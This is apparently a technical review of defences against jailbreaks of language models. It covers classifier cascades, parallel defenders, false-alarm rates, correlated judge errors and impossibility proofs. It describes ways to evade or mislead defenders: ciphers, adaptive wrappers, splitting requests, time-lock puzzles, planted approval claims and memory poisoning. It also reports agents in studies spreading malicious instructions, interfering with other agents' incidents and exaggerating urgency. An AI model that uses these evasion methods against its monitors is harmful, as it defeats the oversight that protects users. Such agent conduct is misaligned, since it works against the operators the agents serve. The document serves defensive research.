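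OpenAI runs activation classifiers on every token of its internal workloads and passes possible problems to increasingly expensive automated investigators. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which would be far too slow for filtering replies but may be fast enough to stop a job that runs for days.

Anthropic's newer products follow the same general pattern. The press report *Anthropic says these topics are too dangerous to let its Fable 5 model talk about* (2026) describes classifiers on Claude Fable 5 that look for banned subjects and jailbreak attempts. External teams spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic set these safeguards stricter than it would have liked and reported false alarms in under 5% of test sessions. This is hard to compare with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many messages. At 0.05% per message, a session would need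 about 100 messages to have a 5% chance of a refusal.

Anthropic runs a probe on all Claude Opus 5 traffic and uses a language-model classifier to check whatever the probe flags, according to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products. Anthropic also varies its safeguards by model. Claude Sonnet 5 has lighter cyber safeguards because it is much less capable at hacking than Anthropic's strongest models.

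### Guarding subjects instead of methods

A guard limited to particular subjects, like a general guard, does not need to recognise the jailbreak method. However, it blocks only content on the subjects in its constitution or list of threats. A classifier trained on weapons questions will let through a jailbreak that asks for a fraudulent email, and the primary model will then write the email unless its own training makes it refuse.

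The companies' classifiers do cover some jailbreak methods. Cunningham and colleagues say they train their prompt classifiers to block ciphers, and Fable 5's classifiers screen for jailbreak attempts as well as certain subjects. But a single classifier learns these methods along with the harmful content, without a separate defender for each family of jailbreaks or a router to choose between them.

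Dividing the work by subject also lets a developer lift a restriction for people who need it, which would make little sense for a restriction on an attack technique such as writing in cipher. NeuralTrust reports that Opus 5 helps any user look for security flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where it is more often a sign of an attack. It also reports that vetted security professionals can have blocks removed. OpenAI runs similar programmes for security and biology.

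Security staff sometimes write a small working attack to prove that a flaw is real, and standard safeguards block much of this legitimate work. On a set of such tasks, Astra completed 2.4% with its standard safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to verified defenders.

### Running the defender beside the model

Most defenders that use a second language model make the user wait. In *SELFDEFEND*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this delay by running the defender at the same time as the primary model.

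1. The system sends the prompt to both models at once.
2. The primary model starts writing its reply. The defender looks for a harmful part of the prompt or, in another version, for a harmful intention behind it.
3. If the defender finds nothing, it answers "No", and the system releases the reply.
4. If it finds something, the system withholds the reply and can use the defender's answer to explain why.

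The defender usually finishes before the model it protects because it writes only one word. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were used as both defender and protected model, three of the four configurations added no delay for over 95% of ordinary prompts. On jailbreaks, the average extra delay was 0.06 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 0.35 seconds with GPT-4. The attack success rate fell to an average of 23.6% with GPT-3.5 and 5.0% with GPT-4. With GPT-4, the share of 805 ordinary prompts that passed also fell slightly, by 2.77%.

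A second GPT-4 call on every prompt was expensive, so the researchers trained Llama-2-7B to imitate GPT-4's judgements on 38,961 prompts. The average delay it added to ordinary prompts was at most 0.01 seconds, and the largest delay across the attacks fell from 1.56 seconds to 0.39. The small model did better than seven other defences in 55 of 60 combinations of attack and primary model.

All these primary models are now old, but the arithmetic of delay still applies. If the defender takes t(d) seconds and the primary model has something to show after t(p) seconds, the user's extra wait is

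t(d) when the defender goes first, and max(0, t(d) − t(p)) when both start together.

If a service shows the whole reply at once, t(p) may be several seconds, and screening in parallel adds no wait. If it streams the reply word by word, t(p) is only the time to the first word, so screening in parallel hides less of the delay. The defender has more time again when the model reasons at length before answering.

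Later systems also run alongside the primary model, but they check more than the prompt. Anthropic's exchange classifier continues checking as the reply is generated, and OpenAI's activation classifiers can interrupt a reply. Checking the reply matters for requests that look harmless until the model answers them.

### Comparing the costs

Running the defender in parallel with the primary model saves time but no computing, because the defender still reads every prompt and the primary model does some work on replies that the system then throws away. Staging saves computing and usually time as well. In an invented example, a slower defender takes 0.6 seconds and uses ten units of computing, while a faster one takes 0.1 seconds, uses one unit, and passes 10% of prompts to the slower one. The primary model shows its first word after 0.4 seconds.

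| Arrangement | Defender calls per prompt | Extra wait | Compute per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive defender first | 1 | 0.6 s | 10 units |
| Expensive defender in parallel | 1 | 0.2 s | 10 units |
| Cheap then expensive, before the model | 1.1 | 0.1 s for 90%, 0.7 s for 10% | 2 units |
| Cheap then expensive, in parallel | 1.1 | none for 90%, 0.3 s for 10% | 2 units |

Neither method helps much with a team of agents that judges finished replies. AutoDefense's three agents took about seven seconds and could start only after the primary model had finished. The rule memory's extra calls are less of a problem, because its judge runs after the user has the answer.

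Screening causes more delay and more false alarms when the primary model is an agent that works in many steps. Mia and colleagues point out in their September 2026 review that a defence may have to run at each stage of planning, tool use and checking, and for each message between agents. Over 30 steps, a delay of 0.6 seconds per step adds up to 18 seconds. False alarms also add up over the steps, as they do over several defenders. A defender that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, with each error independent of the others, would raise at least one false alarm in 26% of harmless 30-step tasks.

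### Security against usefulness

Mia and colleagues argue for measuring security, usefulness and efficiency together, since a defence can improve one while worsening the others. They ran nine attacks on two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared defences that work without retraining the model. Each defence's effect depended on the model, the attack and the part of the agent under attack. Defences could also substantially increase false refusals, lower the quality of the agent's work and slow it down.

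A monitor stops fewer attacks as the primary model improves. OpenAI tested its models without monitors on jailbreaks it had generated to defeat earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused 5.8% of those about high-risk biology, and Astra refused 97.3%. A monitor that caught 90% of the attacks that got past the model would stop about 85 in every 100 attacks for GPT-5.6 Sol but only two or three for Astra, with the same false refusals and computing bill. The test overstates Astra's robustness, because the prompts were chosen to break older models and attackers will write new ones. Even so, a defence that was well worth using in 2024 may not be now.

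SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra together with its safeguards. The combined system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

How much weight each of these two changes deserves depends on the harm. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but tests open models without classifiers. A proprietary model's score can therefore partly reflect its defenders, which makes the index a better guide to products than to the models inside them.

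### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a defender catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of a million requests, it flags 950 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. The share of alarms that are attacks is

950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%.

A second defender that checks only the flagged requests can improve this a great deal. The size of the improvement depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the table, the second defender catches 95% of the attacks it receives.

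| Arrangement | Attacks blocked, out of 1,000 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 999,000 | Share of blocks that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defender | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Second defender wrongly flags 1% of what it receives | 903 | 100 | 90% |
| Second defender wrongly flags 20% of what it receives | 903 | 1,998 | 31% |
| First defender loosened, second wrongly flags 1% | 941 | 999 | 48% |

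The 20% row is probably closer to reality than the row above it. The first defender has already wrongly flagged any harmless request that reaches the second, so that request is likely to be a hard case. This is a good reason to combine defenders that work differently, as Anthropic does with its probe and classifier. OpenAI likewise trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together.

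Adding the second defender also lets through 47 more attacks, because an attack now passes if either defender misses it. In the last row, the developer compensates by making the first defender flag more requests, so that it catches 99% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless requests. The pair then blocks almost as many attacks as the single defender did, with a tenth of the false refusals. However, the second defender now reads about 10% of all traffic instead of 1%, so this works only if the developer can afford to run it that often.

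Anthropic's final system uses the same design. Of every 100,000 requests, the probe sends about 5,500 to the next stage, and the system refuses about 50. The true rate of attacks on the topics it guards is unknown. If that rate were one in 100,000, at most about one refusal in 50 would be correct.

Because so many alarms are false, the response to each one should be mild. An honest user who is refused loses one answer, but banning accounts after a single alarm would mostly punish honest users. OpenAI says that accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one, and that it may then restrict or ban them. Repeated alarms are better evidence, and with the single defender above, a second independent alarm from the same user would raise the probability of an attacker from 8.7% to 90%. But a virologist's alarms are not independent, because the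 same harmless work sets off the defender every day.

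## Can the defender agents themselves be attacked?

A defender agent that runs on a language model has much the same weakness as the model it protects. It receives its developer's instructions and the text it has to judge as one sequence of tokens, so it can mistake part of the text for an instruction. An attacker can therefore try to influence the verdict through the wording of the text. For example, the reader who wants the murderer's name might falsely claim that the publisher has approved the gossip scene. The defender should judge this claim as part of the message, but it may accept it as fact.

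Perplexity filters and word-counting classifiers do not follow instructions, so an attacker cannot influence them with a false claim. But they classify text by a few measurable features, and an attacker can write text without those features.

### Which parts are exposed

In the table, "demonstrated" means that an experiment produced the failure. "Inferred" means that the failure follows from how such systems are designed.

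| Part | What a failure would cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | It passes harmful text | Demonstrated against published defences |
| Judge | It blocks an honest user, for instance because someone planted suspicious wording in a web page the user asks about | Inferred |
| Judge | It gives no verdict, and the system treats this as approval | Missing verdicts demonstrated in graders, the rest inferred |
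| Router | It sends a jailbreak to the wrong specialist, or to none | Inferred |
| Messages between agents | One misled agent misleads the others | Demonstrated among cooperating agents, inferred for teams of defenders |
| Memory that learns | It stores a rule that permits harmful requests or blocks harmless ones | Demonstrated for other agents, inferred for defenders |

A judge model may fail to return a verdict, and this failure is easy to overlook. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used a language model to grade 8,003 replies to attacks. The model refused to grade 240 of them, apparently because of its own safety training, and another grader judged 167 of those 240 to be successful attacks. A judge in a deployed defence that behaved the same way would tend to return no verdict when the reply was harmful.

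A router gives the attacker a way around the specialists. In Hu and Hooi's rule memory, for example, an attacker whose message is labelled benign avoids every rule.

A corrupted memory could do the most lasting damage, because one user's messages can change how the system treats everyone else. If an attacker got Hu and Hooi's system to store a rule against a harmless kind of request, it would refuse such requests from honest users until someone removed the rule. A guard retrained on recent jailbreaks has a similar weakness, since attackers write the examples it learns from.

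### How malicious instructions spread between agents

The best evidence about messages between agents comes from a simulated chemistry laboratory in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025). The seven agents running it, including a manager and an engineer in charge of the robot, were doing ordinary laboratory work rather than screening text.

1. The manager received a normal research task and began to assign work by message.
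2. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the other five agents. They spared the manager because of its authority, and the engineer because it would probably have acted at once without spreading the instruction.
3. The run ended when an agent ordered the robot to do something that would destroy the laboratory, when the agents stopped sending messages, or when they reached a message limit.

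The researchers tried four defences, applying each to every agent. Two were safety instructions. The passive one told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active one also told them to stop such messages from spreading. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. In the passive vaccine the agent refused the message, and in the active one it also warned its colleagues. None of the four mentioned the kind of attack used in the test.

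To measure this drawback, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how often they complied. The table shows average percentages across five OpenAI models from 2024.

| Defence | Runs without the harmful outcome | Harmless unusual instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Passive instruction | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Active instruction | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3 | 87.5 |
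| Active vaccine | 90.0 | 87.6 |

Peigné and colleagues describe a potential trade-off between security and cooperation. On average, only the safety instructions reduced cooperation, and the difference between instructions and vaccines was largest with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With that model, the active instruction and the passive vaccine both prevented every harmful outcome, but the active instruction cut compliance with harmless instructions from 91.7% to 16.7%, while the vaccine left it unchanged.

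A defence that works for one model can fail for another. The passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, which avoided the harmful outcome in half of the runs with or without it. GPT-3.5 did worse with the safety instructions than without them, but this could be chance because each result comes from only 36 runs. The active vaccine's lead over the active instruction is also within the margin of error.

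The cooperation test is narrow too. The researchers acknowledge that an agent that follows an odd but harmless order is not necessarily good at joint research. They also used only simple attacks, which did not adapt to the defences.

The agents mostly passed the malicious instruction on in their own words, so a filter that searched messages between agents for the original text would have missed most of the copies.

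A team of defenders gives an attacker less to exploit. AutoDefense's agents speak in a fixed order and cannot operate a robot, so the worst they can do is reach a wrong verdict. This may have happened in Wit and Pang's reproduction, when an analyser's summary misled the judge. The loss of cooperation probably has a counterpart here, because a judge told to distrust everything it reads would refuse honest users more often.

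*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compared five designs for teams of agents. It found that when a central agent hands out a task one small step at a time, the agents that carry out the steps may not recognise a harmful aim. Agents also sometimes ignored another agent's warning and carried on. In a team of defenders, an alarm from any agent should therefore have a fixed consequence, such as withholding the reply until a further check, because the judge can ignore an alarm that is only one more message to consider.

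### Why a fixed test set overstates robustness

Most published results for specialised defenders, including those for AutoDefense and MoJE, come from fixed sets of jailbreaks that usually predate the defence and target other models. A low attack success rate shows that the defender stops old attacks, but a real attacker can study the defender's refusals and change the prompt.

Suppose a defender stops 99 of the 100 jailbreak wrappers in a test set, so the attack success rate is 1%. An attacker who tries all 100 finds the one that works and keeps using it, so that attacker's success rate approaches 100%.

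Defences perform much worse when the attacker designs or adjusts each attack with the defence in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), such adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the published defences tested, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Alotaibi and Ahmed show how strongly a defender's score depends on the attack. They chose to protect Vicuna-7B because defences around it would sometimes fail. A perplexity filter blocked every prompt with an optimised suffix but none of 100 fluent prompts written by an automated search that took the filter into account. Llama Guard was far more consistent and blocked at least 96% of prompts in each class. It cut the success rate of the fluent attack from 74% to 3%. But a second kind of attack, in which a model rewrites its own prompts, still succeeded in 19% of attempts with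 a thirtieth of the search budget.

Improving a defender's score on a fixed set of attacks may therefore do little for its security. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector scoring ten percent better on a fixed benchmark is usually not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. Adaptive tests are also limited, because a failed attack shows only that one attacker failed with a given budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends including human attackers, as Anthropic did when it tested its classifiers.

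### What is a second defender worth?

If one defender can fail, an obvious answer is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same attacks. Let p₁ and p₂ be their miss rates on the same set of attacks, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share of attacks that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each defender misses 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

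| Correlation between misses | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10.0% |

The second defender stops nine in ten of the attacks that the first one lets through if their misses are independent, but fewer than half if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

Real judges are closer to the second case. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested defenders that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Two language-model judges from the same developer each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that a defender ought to block. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases. They did so in 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43.

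Pairing a judge with a list of 174 fixed text patterns worked much better. The list missed 13.4% of the actions on its own, more than either judge did. Together, the list and one of the judges missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Larger panels of judges lose value in the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. They estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches the standard formula

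n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5.

Judges may miss the same cases because they share a flaw, or because some cases are hard for any judge. Yang could not separate the two causes. Case difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the method. The distinction matters because a developer can replace a judge that has a particular flaw, but a new judge may also struggle with the hard cases.

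Neither of these studies involved an adaptive attacker, who can raise the correlation between the defenders' misses by looking for attacks that get past both. Suppose two defenders each miss 10% of attacks independently, and an attacker then finds one wrapper that both miss. If a tenth of all attacks come to use that wrapper, each defender's miss rate rises to 19%, and the share of attacks that get past both rises from 1% to 10.9%. The correlation rises from 0 to 0.47, even though the defenders haven't changed.

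A developer cannot tell how strong a system is by testing its parts separately. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their stack of safeguards as a whole, more attacks succeeded than expected from the separate tests, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. Based on the separate tests, the seven safeguards together should have refused 60% of harmless requests, but they refused 83%.

### Making defenders harder to attack

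**Hiding the user's prompt.** AutoDefense's agents read only the reply, which shields them from the wrapper's instructions but also hides any instruction to disguise the answer. A system could use two judges, one with the prompt and one without, and let either block the reply. An attack would then have to get past both judges, but a mistake by either one would be enough to block a harmless reply.

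**Using different base models.** A wrapper that misleads one model may not mislead another, so running the defenders on different models should reduce shared misses. The benefit seems modest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or architecture, and also between more accurate models. The two most accurate judges could therefore miss many of the same attacks.

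Yang expresses the value of a pair as an equivalent number of independent defenders:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the two separate miss rates. The invented pair above, with a correlation of 0.5, is worth ln(0.055) / ln(0.1) = 1.26 defenders. When a referral to a human counted as a miss, pairs of judges from one developer were worth 1.22 to 1.32. Pairing judges with one from another company, DeepSeek, gave 1.26 to 1.34, which is hardly better. The text patterns and one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09.

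A likely reason is that developers train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which reviews similar evidence about AI-written software, says that different vendor labels are weak evidence that models are independent. It recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes, as well as at the start.

Defender agents that can send each other any text can pass on a malicious instruction. Limiting each message to a number from 1 to 5 or a label from a short list prevents this, although a misled agent can still send a wrong value. THRD, which judges whole conversations, already works partly this way, because a fixed formula combines its modules' ratings and warnings.

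The evidence for requiring agents to communicate in a strict format is indirect. The spread that Peigné and colleagues observed depended on free text, which such a format would rule out. But the failures that Arora and colleagues found arose partly because agents received too little context. A sensible compromise is to restrict what the agents say to each other but give the final judge the original text. The attacker's words could still influence the judge, but other agents could no longer endorse them.

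Fixed code can handle checks that need no judgement, and an attacker cannot persuade an ordinary program that compares two values. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested such a check on pairs of competing agents that handled security incidents. Each agent was responsible for one incident, but the software allowed it to change both. Without a defence, agents interfered with the other's incident in 3, 27 and 24 of 40 runs, depending on the model.

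The fixed check looks up who is responsible for an incident and refuses any action by someone else. It was bound to block every violation, and did, because the study defined a violation by the same rule. The result confirms that the program works but is not evidence about harder cases.

A language-model judge also blocked every violation and made no false refusals by the study's main definition, but it needed 10 to 30 extra model calls per run, at a median of 0.82 seconds each. The fixed check needed none. Kanchi did not test attacks designed to mislead the judge, so the fixed check's main advantage, that an attacker cannot persuade it to allow a violation, is inferred from its design.

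Neither defence stopped all the harm. An agent could still exaggerate the urgency of its own incident to push the other agent back in the queue without breaking any rule about responsibility. In one run, this made the other agent miss its deadline.

Fixed checks have also held up against an attacker that adapts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary application code checked the model's replies, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. But a program can search for a few known secrets much more easily than it can recognise harmful advice.

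Fixed code is brittle when it has to replace judgement. Yang's text patterns missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections, one of which the developers had used to tune them. They missed 53% in a third collection, which came from areas the patterns did not cover, such as cloud security. Adding patterns for cloud systems reduced the overall miss rate by a fifth. The new patterns caught no actions that a team of three judges would have missed, because those cases were already easy for the judges.

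Several parts of a jailbreak defence need no judgement. A program can withhold the reply unless the judge returned one of the permitted verdicts, which would deal with the missing verdicts described earlier. It can also count a user's attempts, enforce limits on which tools the primary model may use, and ensure that an alarm from one agent has an effect. A judge is still needed to decide whether a scene gives away the murderer.

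### What theory rules out

Two papers argue that some filtering problems have no complete solution, however good the defender. Their conclusions depend on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered a filter that judges the meaning of a reply without knowing what the user asked. They made two assumptions:

- The primary model can apply any reversible transformation, such as a cipher, to its reply when the user asks.
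- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter does not know which one they have in mind.

They also require the filter to be consistent, so if it forbids a text, it must also forbid any encoded version that the user can decode. Suppose the filter receives a recipe for soup. Under some code, that recipe stands for the murderer's name, and the filter cannot rule out that the user is using this code. The same is true of every other reply, so a consistent filter must block everything or allow everything.

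Real models do not fully satisfy the first assumption, because they make mistakes when they apply complicated transformations, as they did in Anthropic's tests of disguised answers. The result also does not apply to a filter that reads the prompt and the reply together, because such a filter may find the instruction to encode the answer.

Defенders that read the prompt face another difficulty, because a prompt can contain a program and, by Rice's theorem, no general method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept this, but cite the long struggle to detect malicious software as a sign that the problem is also hard in practice.

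They also describe attackers who split a harmful request into harmless parts. If the attacker asks for each part in a separate conversation, no single conversation reveals the harmful request, so even a defender that reads whole conversations has nothing to flag. The attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them, so this works less well for someone who lacks expertise.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem, managing a risk they cannot remove. The two remaining options are to limit the model to replies that people have approved in advance, which makes it safer but much less useful, and to control access so that untrusted users and documents cannot reach sensitive tools or data.

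Ball and colleagues studied filters that do read the prompt. Their main result concerns a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects, and it relies on time-lock puzzles. These are problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve, even with many processors working at once. One example is to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but anyone else has to square a number t times in a row. In the proof, an ordinary-looking prompt conceals a harmful request that only the solution reveals. The model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not, so the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

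The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not that any current model works this way. The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit this is contrived, but say that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that thieves used to steal over $60 million in 2016. They also prove results against slower and more powerful filters, but these results require the model to share a secret with the attacker or publish a key that the attacker uses.

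Their result for replies applies only to harm that is hard to recognise. It shows that a malicious model could produce harmful replies that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even a filter that runs for longer than the model. They note that building a filter is trivial if the harm in a reply is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a reply that names the murderer in plain words, and more on a business plan whose damage appears only after someone has carried it out.

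These results leave two options for a prompt filter. It can be about as powerful as the primary model, although this takes a lot of compute and raises the question of who checks the filter. Or it can have access to the model's internals, a case the proofs do not cover. But access alone does not make a defender reliable. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained a probe on Vicuna's internal activity that blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the fluent prompts written to evade it.
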